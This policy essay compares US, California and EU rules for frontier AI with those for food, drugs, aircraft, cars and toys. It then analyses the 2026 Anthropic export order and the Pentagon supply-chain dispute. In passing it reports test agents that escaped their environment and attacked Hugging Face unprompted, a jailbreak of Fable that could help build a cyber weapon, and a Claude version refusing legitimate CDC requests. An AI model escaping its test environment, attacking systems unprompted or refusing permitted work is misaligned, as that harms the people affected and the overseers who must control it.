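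| Car | States license dealers | Maker certifies safety; emissions need federal approval | Yes | Spot tests | Yes, safety defects within five working days | Yes | About $28,000 per violation, up to about $139 million for a related series |
| Children's toy | No | Yes, tests by an approved laboratory | Yes | Spot checks | Yes, serious hazards within 24 hours | Yes, after a hearing | $120,000 per violation, up to $17.15 million for a related series |
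| Ordinary phone app | No | Only the app store's private review | No general ones; privacy rules for children | No | Mostly only data breaches | No general recall power | About $53,000 per violation of some federal rules |
| Frontier model, US federal law | No | No; tests are voluntary | No specific ones | No | No general duty | No recall power | Under general law only |
| Frontier model, California | No | No; published report | Only the developer's own framework | No | Yes, critical incidents | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
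| Frontier model, EU | No; developer notifies the Commission | Developer tests its own model | Yes, in broad terms | Commission can demand access and evaluate | Yes, serious incidents | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Tegmark's claim holds up well for US federal law. A sandwich shop owner must get a permit, follow detailed standards and let inspectors in. No federal law written for AI places equivalent duties on a frontier developer. The table's rows for an app and a frontier model are almost the same, so federal law treats the most capable AI systems much like a game or calendar app.

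California requires more paperwork for frontier AI than for an app, as well as incident reports, but it does not inspect or license developers. The EU's powers over AI come closest to those over ordinary products. However, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the EU's reporting duty depends on how the law defines a "serious incident", and that its scope is legally uncertain.

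### Approval, self-certification and recall

The work behind a "yes" in the table can take a morning or a decade, and the fees also vary. New York City charges $280 for a restaurant permit. The FDA's fee for reviewing a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.68 million in fiscal year 2026, roughly 16,700 times as much.

The fee is a small part of what a new drug costs. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office put the average cost of developing a new drug, including the cost of those that fail, at between less than $1 billion and more than $2 billion. A company must send its plans to the FDA 30 days before it first tests the drug in people, so that the agency can stop the trial if it looks unsafe. The company then runs successive trials to check for side effects, find a suitable dose and measure whether the drug works. The largest trials typically involve 300 to 3,000 people.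 Only about one in eight drugs that enter these trials wins approval. The FDA's own review of a wholly new drug normally takes about a year from application to decision, or eight months for a priority drug.

Even the FDA cannot order a recall of most drugs that have already reached pharmacies. It can withdraw its approval and ask the company to recall the drug, and companies nearly always do.

Airliners need several approvals. The FAA first certifies the design, which it says usually takes five to nine years for a new type of aircraft. It then certifies the manufacturer's production system, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate before an airline can fly it. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf.

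This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about that software while the agency was deciding how to train crews. The FAA had the right to refuse approval, but people at Boeing knew more about the aircraft, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. An approval rule for AI could fail the same way if the developer ran most of the tests and the agency could not repeat them.

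Carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, such as those for brakes and crash protection, and can then sell them without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency buys some cars from dealers to test, investigates complaints and can order a recall. (The Environmental Protection Agency, however, must certify a model's emissions before it goes on sale.) Self-certification gets cars to market faster, but it depends on manufacturers to admit defects. General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014 over an ignition switch that some of its engineers had known was defective for around ten years. A compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths, and NHTSA fined the company $35 million, the legal maximum at the time.

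Toys are regulated under a third system. In 2007 manufacturers recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint, and the next year Congress required makers of children's products to have them tested by an outside laboratory accepted by the CPSC. The laboratory checks for hazards such as lead and small parts that a child could choke on. The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, which creates a conflict of interest, but the maker cannot skip the test or hide a failure and keep selling. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest equivalent in AI, but Anthropic could have declined them.

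A health inspector checks a sandwich shop's refrigerator temperatures and sinks and looks for signs of rats, but the owner can invent a new sandwich every day without anyone's approval. The health department regulates the organisation and its working methods rather than the product.

### The argument from comparable risk

The comparison would be a curiosity if it showed only that the law is uneven. Tegmark uses it to argue for new rules, and the argument has three premises:

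1. Frontier developers have fewer binding safety duties than the makers of these other products.
2. Frontier models are at least as risky as those products.
3. Products with similar risks should carry similar duties.

If all three premises are true, frontier developers should have stricter duties than they do now. People who reject this conclusion disagree about which one is wrong.

### General law and ordinary software

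One objection to the first premise is that AI companies already have to obey the law. Some of what Tegmark's imaginary inspector allows would be illegal. Knowingly helping a terrorist organisation to make biological weapons is a federal crime, whether or not the helper uses AI. Since January 2026, California has required companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be children to take breaks. A developer that harms people through carelessness can also be sued, and courts are now hearing claims for negligence, defective design and deception. Defenders of relying on the courts add that judges can adapt old principles to new facts as they arise, whereas a legislature has to guess what a technology will do.

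But sandwich shops have to obey general law too. An owner who poisons a customer can be sued, yet cities still employ health inspectors. Lawsuits also require a victim, and they come too late if the damage can't be repaired. The objection shows that "not regulated at all" is wrong, but it doesn't refute the first premise, which is about duties that apply before anyone gets hurt.

A related objection is that AI models should be compared with software, not sandwiches. By that standard AI looks less neglected, since regulators don't inspect spreadsheets. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in a passage quoted by Willison that the technology needs no more regulation than databases or transistors do, though reckless uses of it might. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2024 that "restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic's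 Dario Amodei answered that a brain could also be called maths, and that the same reasoning would make anything harmless.

Amodei's reply is correct but limited, and existing law supports a better one. The FAA certifies the software that flies an airliner, and the FDA reviews the software in a pacemaker. American law regulates software according to what it can do to people, and doesn't regulate spreadsheets because they can do little. Chollet could accept this and still argue that it supports rules for particular uses, not for the underlying model. That position was easier to defend when models only answered questions. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They were not part of any regulated product, and no customer had chosen a use for them.

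The blogger worldspiritsockpuppet suspects that AI has escaped regulation mainly because it runs on computers, and most people find it unnatural to regulate the movement of numbers. If so, this explains the lack of regulation but doesn't justify it.

### How large is the risk?

The second premise is the hardest to test. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has long estimated that contaminated food kills about 3,000 Americans a year. Nothing comparable has happened with frontier AI. Families have sued over suicides that they blame on chatbots, but the premise rests mostly on catastrophes that have not occurred.

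A simple calculation shows what someone has to believe. If p is the yearly probability of a catastrophe and N the number of people it would kill, the expected number of deaths per year is

p × N.

For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, expected deaths from AI equal the 3,000 deaths from food when p is 0.3% a year. Someone who puts the probability at 1% should expect 10,000 deaths a year from AI, more than three times the toll from food, while someone who puts it at one in 100,000 should expect ten. Both could accept every fact about the 2026 incidents and still disagree about whether AI is more dangerous than food.

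The comparison understates the case for regulation in one respect, because the 3,000 deaths occur despite a century of food inspection. Without it, there would presumably be more. A fair comparison would be between unregulated AI and unregulated food, but nobody has reliable figures for either.

Developers' documents give the premise some support. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks in September, and no sandwich shop could do damage on the scale this rating covers. The July break-in is weaker evidence. Tegmark himself told Democracy Now! that it had not caused any enormous harm, and called it a canary in the coal mine. It showed that agents could leave a test environment and attack other companies without anyone telling them to. That makes larger accidents more plausible but is little evidence of how likely they are.

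Some duties make sense even if the exact probability of harm is unknown. An incident report takes little work, so it would be worth requiring even if the risk were quite small. Delaying every model by a year would need a much stronger case.

### Would similar risks call for similar rules?

American law does not follow the third premise, although it sounds fair. Airliners need federal safety approval before they can carry passengers and cars do not, even though cars killed about 39,000 people in the United States in 2024 and airliners kill almost nobody in a typical year. Airliners may be that safe partly because they need approval. But European countries approve the safety of new car models before sale, so the same product, with much the same dangers, can fall under either system. Knowing how risky AI is would therefore not settle whether it should have a regulator like the FDA, NHTSA or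 a health inspector.

Tegmark told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons on 2 February 2026 that AI companies should have to show independent, government-appointed experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. He suggested starting with child safety, which has support in both American parties, and then adding tests for national security dangers such as help with bioweapons. He answered the charge that he wants to pause AI by saying that Canada's drug approval requirement has not paused medicine (openparliament.ca).

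The FDA approves a drug for particular uses at particular doses, and can measure its effects on patients with the disease. A general-purpose AI model has no such list of uses. The same model may be used to teach a child algebra and to debug a bank's software, and its developer can't predict most of what customers will ask. Bronwyn Howell argued in a 2024 discussion published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that no single company controls the whole supply chain, since models contain code from elsewhere and other businesses build on them. She doubted that engineering-style product safety rules would fit AI.

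Other industries offer partial answers to the problem of regulating a product with many uses. Doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA never considered, so approval has never covered everything people do with a product. Regulators also test a car's brakes regardless of where the owner plans to drive. An agency could test a model for a few serious dangers, such as whether it can guide an amateur through making a virus, and leave its other uses alone.

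Tegmark thinks such a test would also change how companies build models. In Masters of Scale's *What it means to be raised by AI*, a conversation recorded at MIT in 2026, he predicted that developers would remove advanced virology from the training data of their ordinary models to pass, and sell a special version to approved laboratories. Removing the material would help them pass because users cannot get a model to reveal material it never learned.

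This could work for a narrow body of knowledge like virology. It would be much harder for cyberattacks, the danger that worried officials most in 2026, because a model that can find and fix flaws in software has most of the skills it needs to exploit them. Removing those skills would ruin the product. Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist who took part in the same conversation, added that some of the worst dangers come from combining fields, and there may be no specialist who could foresee them. A fixed list of tests would miss those dangers.

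Time is also a problem. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and published its safety report on the next version, Mythos 5.2, five months later. If each had needed a year's review, as a new drug does, the first would still have been under review when the second was ready. Reviews of software might be quicker, since testing a model takes hours or weeks and a clinical trial takes years, but the agency would need many more people than CAISI has.

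### Are AI agents products at all?

Anton Leicht, the Carnegie scholar who commented on the June export order, rejects the whole approach. *AI Is Not A Product* gives four reasons why product rules suit advanced AI poorly.

He starts from the premise that the same abilities produce good and bad effects. The knowledge and patience that make a model a good tutor also make it useful to a criminal. Product law deals with harms one at a time, so each interest group would ask for a restriction in its own field, and no one would speak for the benefits lost. He also raises the problem of autonomy. When an ordinary tool causes harm, either the user misused it or the maker built it badly. An agent that works from vague instructions, or for many people at once, may do something that neither its user nor its developer chose, and strict liability for such acts could stop companies from deploying agents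 at all.

The other two reasons concern harms that product rules would miss. Leicht argues that if smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health, no regulator could have prevented it by examining the first iPhone, because the damage came from the spread of many devices and apps. Product rules also normally apply only once a company sells something, so they do not cover a model that escapes its developer's control during internal use.

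Leicht is too hard on product law in one respect, because the FDA does weigh benefits against harms. It approves cancer drugs with terrible side effects because the disease is worse. He could answer that in medicine the same patient usually gets both the benefit and the harm. With AI, a pupil may benefit while a stranger on another continent is harmed, which makes the weighing more political.

His point about internal use is the strongest of the four, because the Hugging Face attack came from agents under test. In 2023, Semafor's interviewer raised a similar problem with Tegmark, asking whether it was already too late once there was an AI to test. Tegmark replied that governments also regulate research on dangerous viruses, not just the sale of the results. This is a good reply, but it abandons the drug comparison for that stage, since a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses needs rules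 on access, staff and procedures long before it has anything to sell.

Leicht also wants policy to move in this direction, towards what he calls inputs, which include the companies that build models and who controls the data and computing power. He favours transparency rules, regulation of developers as organisations, and more work on keeping autonomous systems under control. He would accept some scams, lost jobs and crimes that product rules might have prevented. Those harms would be serious for the people affected, and he does not estimate how many there would be.

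Tegmark's example fits this remedy better than it fits an FDA for AI. His health inspector closes the shop because of rats in the kitchen, without evaluating the sandwiches. An equivalent inspector for AI would check how a developer guards its weights, monitors its agents and handles staff warnings, during training as well as after release. SB 53 requires developers to write down their procedures for much of this, but the state doesn't send inspectors.

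### Would regulation hold the industry back?

Opponents often accept that some rules would reduce risk but think the drawbacks would be too great. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei thought both sides oversimplified, because one saw all regulation as a brake on technology and the other saw it as protection from corporate power. He thought the effect of regulation depended on what it consisted of.

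Tegmark replies that regulated industries have done well. He told Masters of Scale that car sales rose sharply after the seat belt law and that patients trust American medicines because of clinical trials. Both industries have grown under regulation, which shows that strict rules need not destroy an industry. But it doesn't show how large they would have been without those rules, and drug approval delays some useful medicines for years.

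The FDA's powers also developed more slowly than he implies. He traces the agency to anger over a nineteenth-century soothing syrup for babies that contained opioids. The law that followed in 1906 mostly dealt with impure products and false labels, and made companies disclose certain dangerous ingredients, including opiates. Companies did not have to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug until 1938, after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. They did not have to prove that a drug works until 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries. American frontier AI law is close to the 1906 stage, in which companies must disclose certain information about a product to the public and can then sell it.

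### How far the claim is true after 2026

In the United States, the claim that AI is less regulated than a sandwich shop is true of binding safety rules made in advance. Opening a sandwich shop in New York requires official permission, but training or releasing a frontier model anywhere in the country does not. SB 53 has not changed that, and the RAISE Act will not when it takes effect in January. The claim is not true of all law everywhere. The European Commission can take a model off the market and impose a large fine, and China requires a check before a chatbot opens to the public.

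Events in 2026 complicated the claim even at the federal level. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models because of an export order, which showed that the federal government could in practice remove a frontier model from the market without a recall power. The government also had a say in which customers received GPT-5.6 Sol. Sandwich shops have never faced this kind of intervention. An owner who fails an inspection knows which rule the inspector applied, gets the result in writing and can contest it at a hearing, whereas companies hoping to join the administration's "trusted partner" programme could not find out how it worked.

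The government has intervened more in AI without regulating it the way it regulates food. In October, Smith asked for independent evaluators, compulsory incident reports, an emergency brake and a duty to tell victims when a rogue AI agent has broken into their systems. His company sells AI and has an interest in what the rules say, but carmakers, toymakers and drug companies already have versions of most of these duties. Federal officials had blocked a model's release to foreigners before Smith spoke, but they had not created any of these duties for AI.

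## Laws used for purposes they were not written for

In 2026 the Trump administration used export law to take two Anthropic models off the market and procurement law to exclude the company from military work. Congress passed these laws between 2010 and 2018, and none sets conditions for releasing an AI model.

### The June export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected users, but has extra safeguards to stop people from using the model's hacking capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, US and British government testers helped check those safeguards for weaknesses before the launch.

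At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

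The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a customer's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered a French engineer working in Texas and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

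The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's account, given by Trump's adviser David Sacks. In his account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak of Fable that could help make a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort.

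Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The jailbreak had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases.

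The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the jailbreak was. O'Brien reported that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. But Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Officials may also have known more than they disclosed. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that they feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter with it.

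Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to the more than 100 American companies and federal agencies listed in an annex to his letter, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable stayed offline for the public even though it was the version with more safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick had kept the right to change the list "at any time", and that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

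The rest of the order lasted four more days. Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter dated 30 June that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that both models were available again on 1 July.

At the same time, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to government priorities, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic presented these as its own plans, but Lutnick had already cited a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases when he loosened the order on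 26 June.

### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Lutnick did not publish a legal argument with his order, but its structure implies one with four steps.

1. The Commerce Department may control exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. It gets this power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and exercises it through a body of rules called the Export Administration Regulations.
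2. Commerce may tell a single company that it now needs a licence for something, without making a general rule. It does this in an is-informed letter, which takes effect at once and is normally secret.
3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export. An engineer in Ohio who shows restricted designs to an Indian colleague at the next desk may need a licence to export them to India.
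4. Letting a foreign national use a model over the internet releases the model to that person.

The first three steps are established law. Commerce has regularly sent "is-informed" letters to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world rather than a few named buyers.

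The breadth also fits badly with the rule Lutnick cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay written after Bloomberg published the letter, points out that this rule concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Britons too, and identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible. He also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That section suits a new AI model better, but it still applies only if there is an export.

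Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. The Harvard essay gives three reasons to doubt that using a model releases it.

The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, because the customer gets results and not the technology that produced them. A Fable user is in much the same position and never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

Commerce has also written that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because nothing has yet been revealed. In a 2016 rule, it explained that even seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. A foreign user who could in theory extract technology from Fable has therefore not received that technology.

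The essay's third reason comes from ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, and a computer turns it into object code, which is very hard for people to follow. Giving source code to a foreign national in the United States can be a deemed export, but the regulations expressly exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source.

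Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way, so Commerce could argue that giving someone access to a model amounts to giving them a copy. The essay answers that if slow, laborious extraction doesn't make object code count as a release, it shouldn't make access to a model count as one either. The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation might be easier than reconstructing source code. But distillation still takes a great many questions, so the danger would justify limits on heavy or suspicious use much better than a ban on a French engineer who asks ten questions a day.

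Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that an export order might control. The clearest case is the model's weights, but customers never received Fable's weights, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees with access to the file. Some of those employees might be the researchers best able to fix the jailbreak.

An order could instead control dangerous outputs. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which could cover instructions for a cyberattack. This approach avoids the question of whether anything is released to the user, because the user plainly receives the answer. It would not justify banning harmless requests to Fable, such as translating a menu, unless Commerce could show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate them from dangerous ones. The Harvard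 essay adds that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention outputs.

Lutnick chose the broadest option, which is to control all access. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. Congress sometimes passes bills to confirm a power that an agency already has, so the bill suggests this but does not prove it.

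Rozenshtein thought the legal basis at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay found it novel and uncertain. They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter became public. Based on the letter, Commerce's case looks reasonable for the weights but weak for ordinary use.

Other powers would not have helped much. Commerce could have put model weights on its general list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that did this. The president also has emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", a category that may include a model's answers.

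### Why no court settled the question

Legion Legaltech, a startup and Anthropic customer that had built its product on Fable, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported, and indicated it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute.

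Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and the court appears not to have ruled on the legal question. Federal courts usually drop a case once the dispute is over, though they can continue if the government might do the same thing again. The 2018 act also limited Legion's options by exempting export decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. That left mainly claims that officials broke the Constitution or acted wholly outside their powers.

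Anthropic had the strongest interest in a test case, but it chose to comply and negotiate. A company can sensibly obey an order that it thinks is unlawful. Suppose that obeying costs C, that a court would uphold the order with probability q, and that the company would lose F in penalties and other damage if it disobeyed and the court did so. Obeying is cheaper when

C < q × F.

If obeying would cost a company $500 million and disobeying would cost it $5 billion (F) if the government won, the company should obey even when it gives the government a 20% chance of winning, because disobeying has an expected cost of $1 billion. Individuals who wilfully break export law can also go to prison for up to 20 years, which few executives would treat as just another cost.

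On 18 June, a group of House members also wrote to the Commerce Department to ask which laws it relied on, how it had evaluated the models and what it planned to do in future cases (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026)). Such a letter doesn't suspend an order, though it can embarrass the department that issued it.

### A company sets terms for the Pentagon

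In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was trying to restrict what the state could do. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

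That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with data about ordinary people.

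These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it could not see what users asked, change the model or shut it down. If the military had broken the terms, Anthropic might never have found out.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He also gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president put military orders ahead of a company's other business. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

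Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Several agencies cut off access to Claude within hours. But on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

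The Pentagon had some reasonable concerns. An army that depends on a supplier's product needs to know that it will work in a crisis. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had once suggested that the Pentagon could call them for permission to go beyond a limit, which would work poorly during a missile attack. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a commercial version of Claude had refused some legitimate requests until Anthropic fixed the problem. A model's training, unlike a contract clause, can make it refuse requests. These were good reasons to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the change.

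### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge each in a different court. One law applies to military systems for national security, and the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers federal purchases of information technology more widely. Anthropic (2026) distinguished the two in its appeal brief because a ruling on one would not automatically settle the other.

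The military law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 act refers to "any person". Lawmakers were thinking of foreign spies who hide a back door in a router, but a court that reads the 2018 act literally can apply it to an American company with no hostile purpose.

In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had not given it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the military law's definition, and that the law did not let Hegseth bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

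The government had little evidence. Its whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. Michael had warned of back doors, but by the summer the government no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to models after delivery. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly change a model beforehand. Lin noted that this was true of any developer, so only the government's distrust set Anthropic apart, and that distrust rested mainly on what the company had said to the press.

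Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He agreed that judges should review national security decisions, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good argument for ending a contract, but a much weaker one for banning, say, an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails.

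The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under the 2018 act and was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by the act (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Katsas also found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the act's definition of a supply-chain risk did not cover Anthropic.

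The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of the conflict between the two courts, but not their disagreement about the Constitution. Lin asked why officials had acted and found that they wanted to punish speech. The majority in Washington gave more weight to the secretary's responsibility for judging the risks of a new technology. Lin's approach protects better against abuse, but the majority's reduces the risk that a judge will overrule a real security warning, which could cause irreversible harm.

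On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. It cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

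For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere unless a higher court overturns Lin's judgment.

### Who could decide, veto, see and punish

The four tests of authority give different results for the two disputes.

| Test | June export order | Pentagon dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Make | Anthropic launched the models and chose to switch them off for everyone; Commerce decided that foreigners could not use them | Pentagon chose its suppliers and its military operations; Anthropic chose the terms on which it would sell |
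| Veto | Commerce, by withholding a licence, on disputed legal grounds | Either side could refuse the contract; Anthropic could not block a use after delivery |
| See | Anthropic most of all; officials saw test results and Amazon's findings | Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude; only the Pentagon saw how it used Claude |
| Punish | Government, through fines and prosecution | Pentagon, by excluding Anthropic, subject to the courts |

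Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The table supports him only in a narrow sense. Anthropic could refuse to sell Claude without its two limits, as any supplier can refuse a sale, but it could not stop an operation once the Pentagon had the model. Anthropic had influence because the Pentagon wanted Claude.

The export order gave Commerce a veto in practice, whether or not it had one in law. Commerce could use it without knowing much about the models, because Lutnick did not have to specify what a safe version of Fable would look like, and Anthropic had to work out what would satisfy him.

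### Control or only punishment?

A government controls a company's decision if it can get the result it wants. In the Pentagon dispute, the government's power is closer to a power to punish the company for choosing differently. Hegseth wanted Claude without the two limits, but after months of litigation he had no such contract. Anthropic had kept its limits, though it had lost business and feared losing billions of dollars in revenue.

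Hegseth might have gained actual control by using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms. No court has decided whether that law can force a developer to remove limits from a contract or retrain a model. Even if it can, the Pentagon would be relying on unwilling engineers to build and maintain the system, the kind of risk it claimed to be worried about.

The June order came closer to giving the government control. Officials had reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and when the company refused, they used the order to get it withdrawn in an evening. Keeping it off the market was harder, because the order also cut off American companies and allied governments that were using the models for defence, and a long ban would have shaken confidence in the whole American industry. The public had the same models back eighteen days later. The lasting change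 was Anthropic's promise to let officials test future models before release, which gives the government information it would otherwise have to request each time.

Punishing one company can also control others. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the punishment would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. If a developer gives up a limit on military use because of what happened to Anthropic, the Pentagon has decided that developer's policy without having to issue an order. Two weeks after the export order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request.

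A company can survive a punishment that might ruin an ordinary contractor if the government needs its product and cannot easily get it elsewhere. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation of Anthropic in court, the company was discussing Mythos with White House officials. According to press reports cited in Lin's ruling, the Pentagon's own National Security Agency was starting to use it. A company with rivals has less of this protection, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

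### Power without a published standard

Nobody outside the administration knows what test Fable failed. Hoefer describes two tests that officials might have applied. Under an incremental-risk test, they would ask whether the model lets an enemy do something that existing models do not. Under a capability test, they would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if many other models had it too.

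Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary developer, has a model that can find serious flaws in banking software, and three models already on sale can do the same. Larkmoor's model would pass the incremental test, because attackers could use the other three if it were banned, but all four would fail the capability test. Anthropic's defence of Fable assumed the incremental test. Hoefer thinks there is also a serious argument for the capability test, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. The capability test is also much easier for an agency to apply, since officials need to examine only one model and don't have to compare it with others.

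Either test would be better than an unknown one, because Larkmoor could check its model against a known test before launch and fix any problems. Without a known standard, its safest course is to ask officials for permission before every launch. That amounts to licensing, but without the written result and the hearing that a sandwich shop owner gets.

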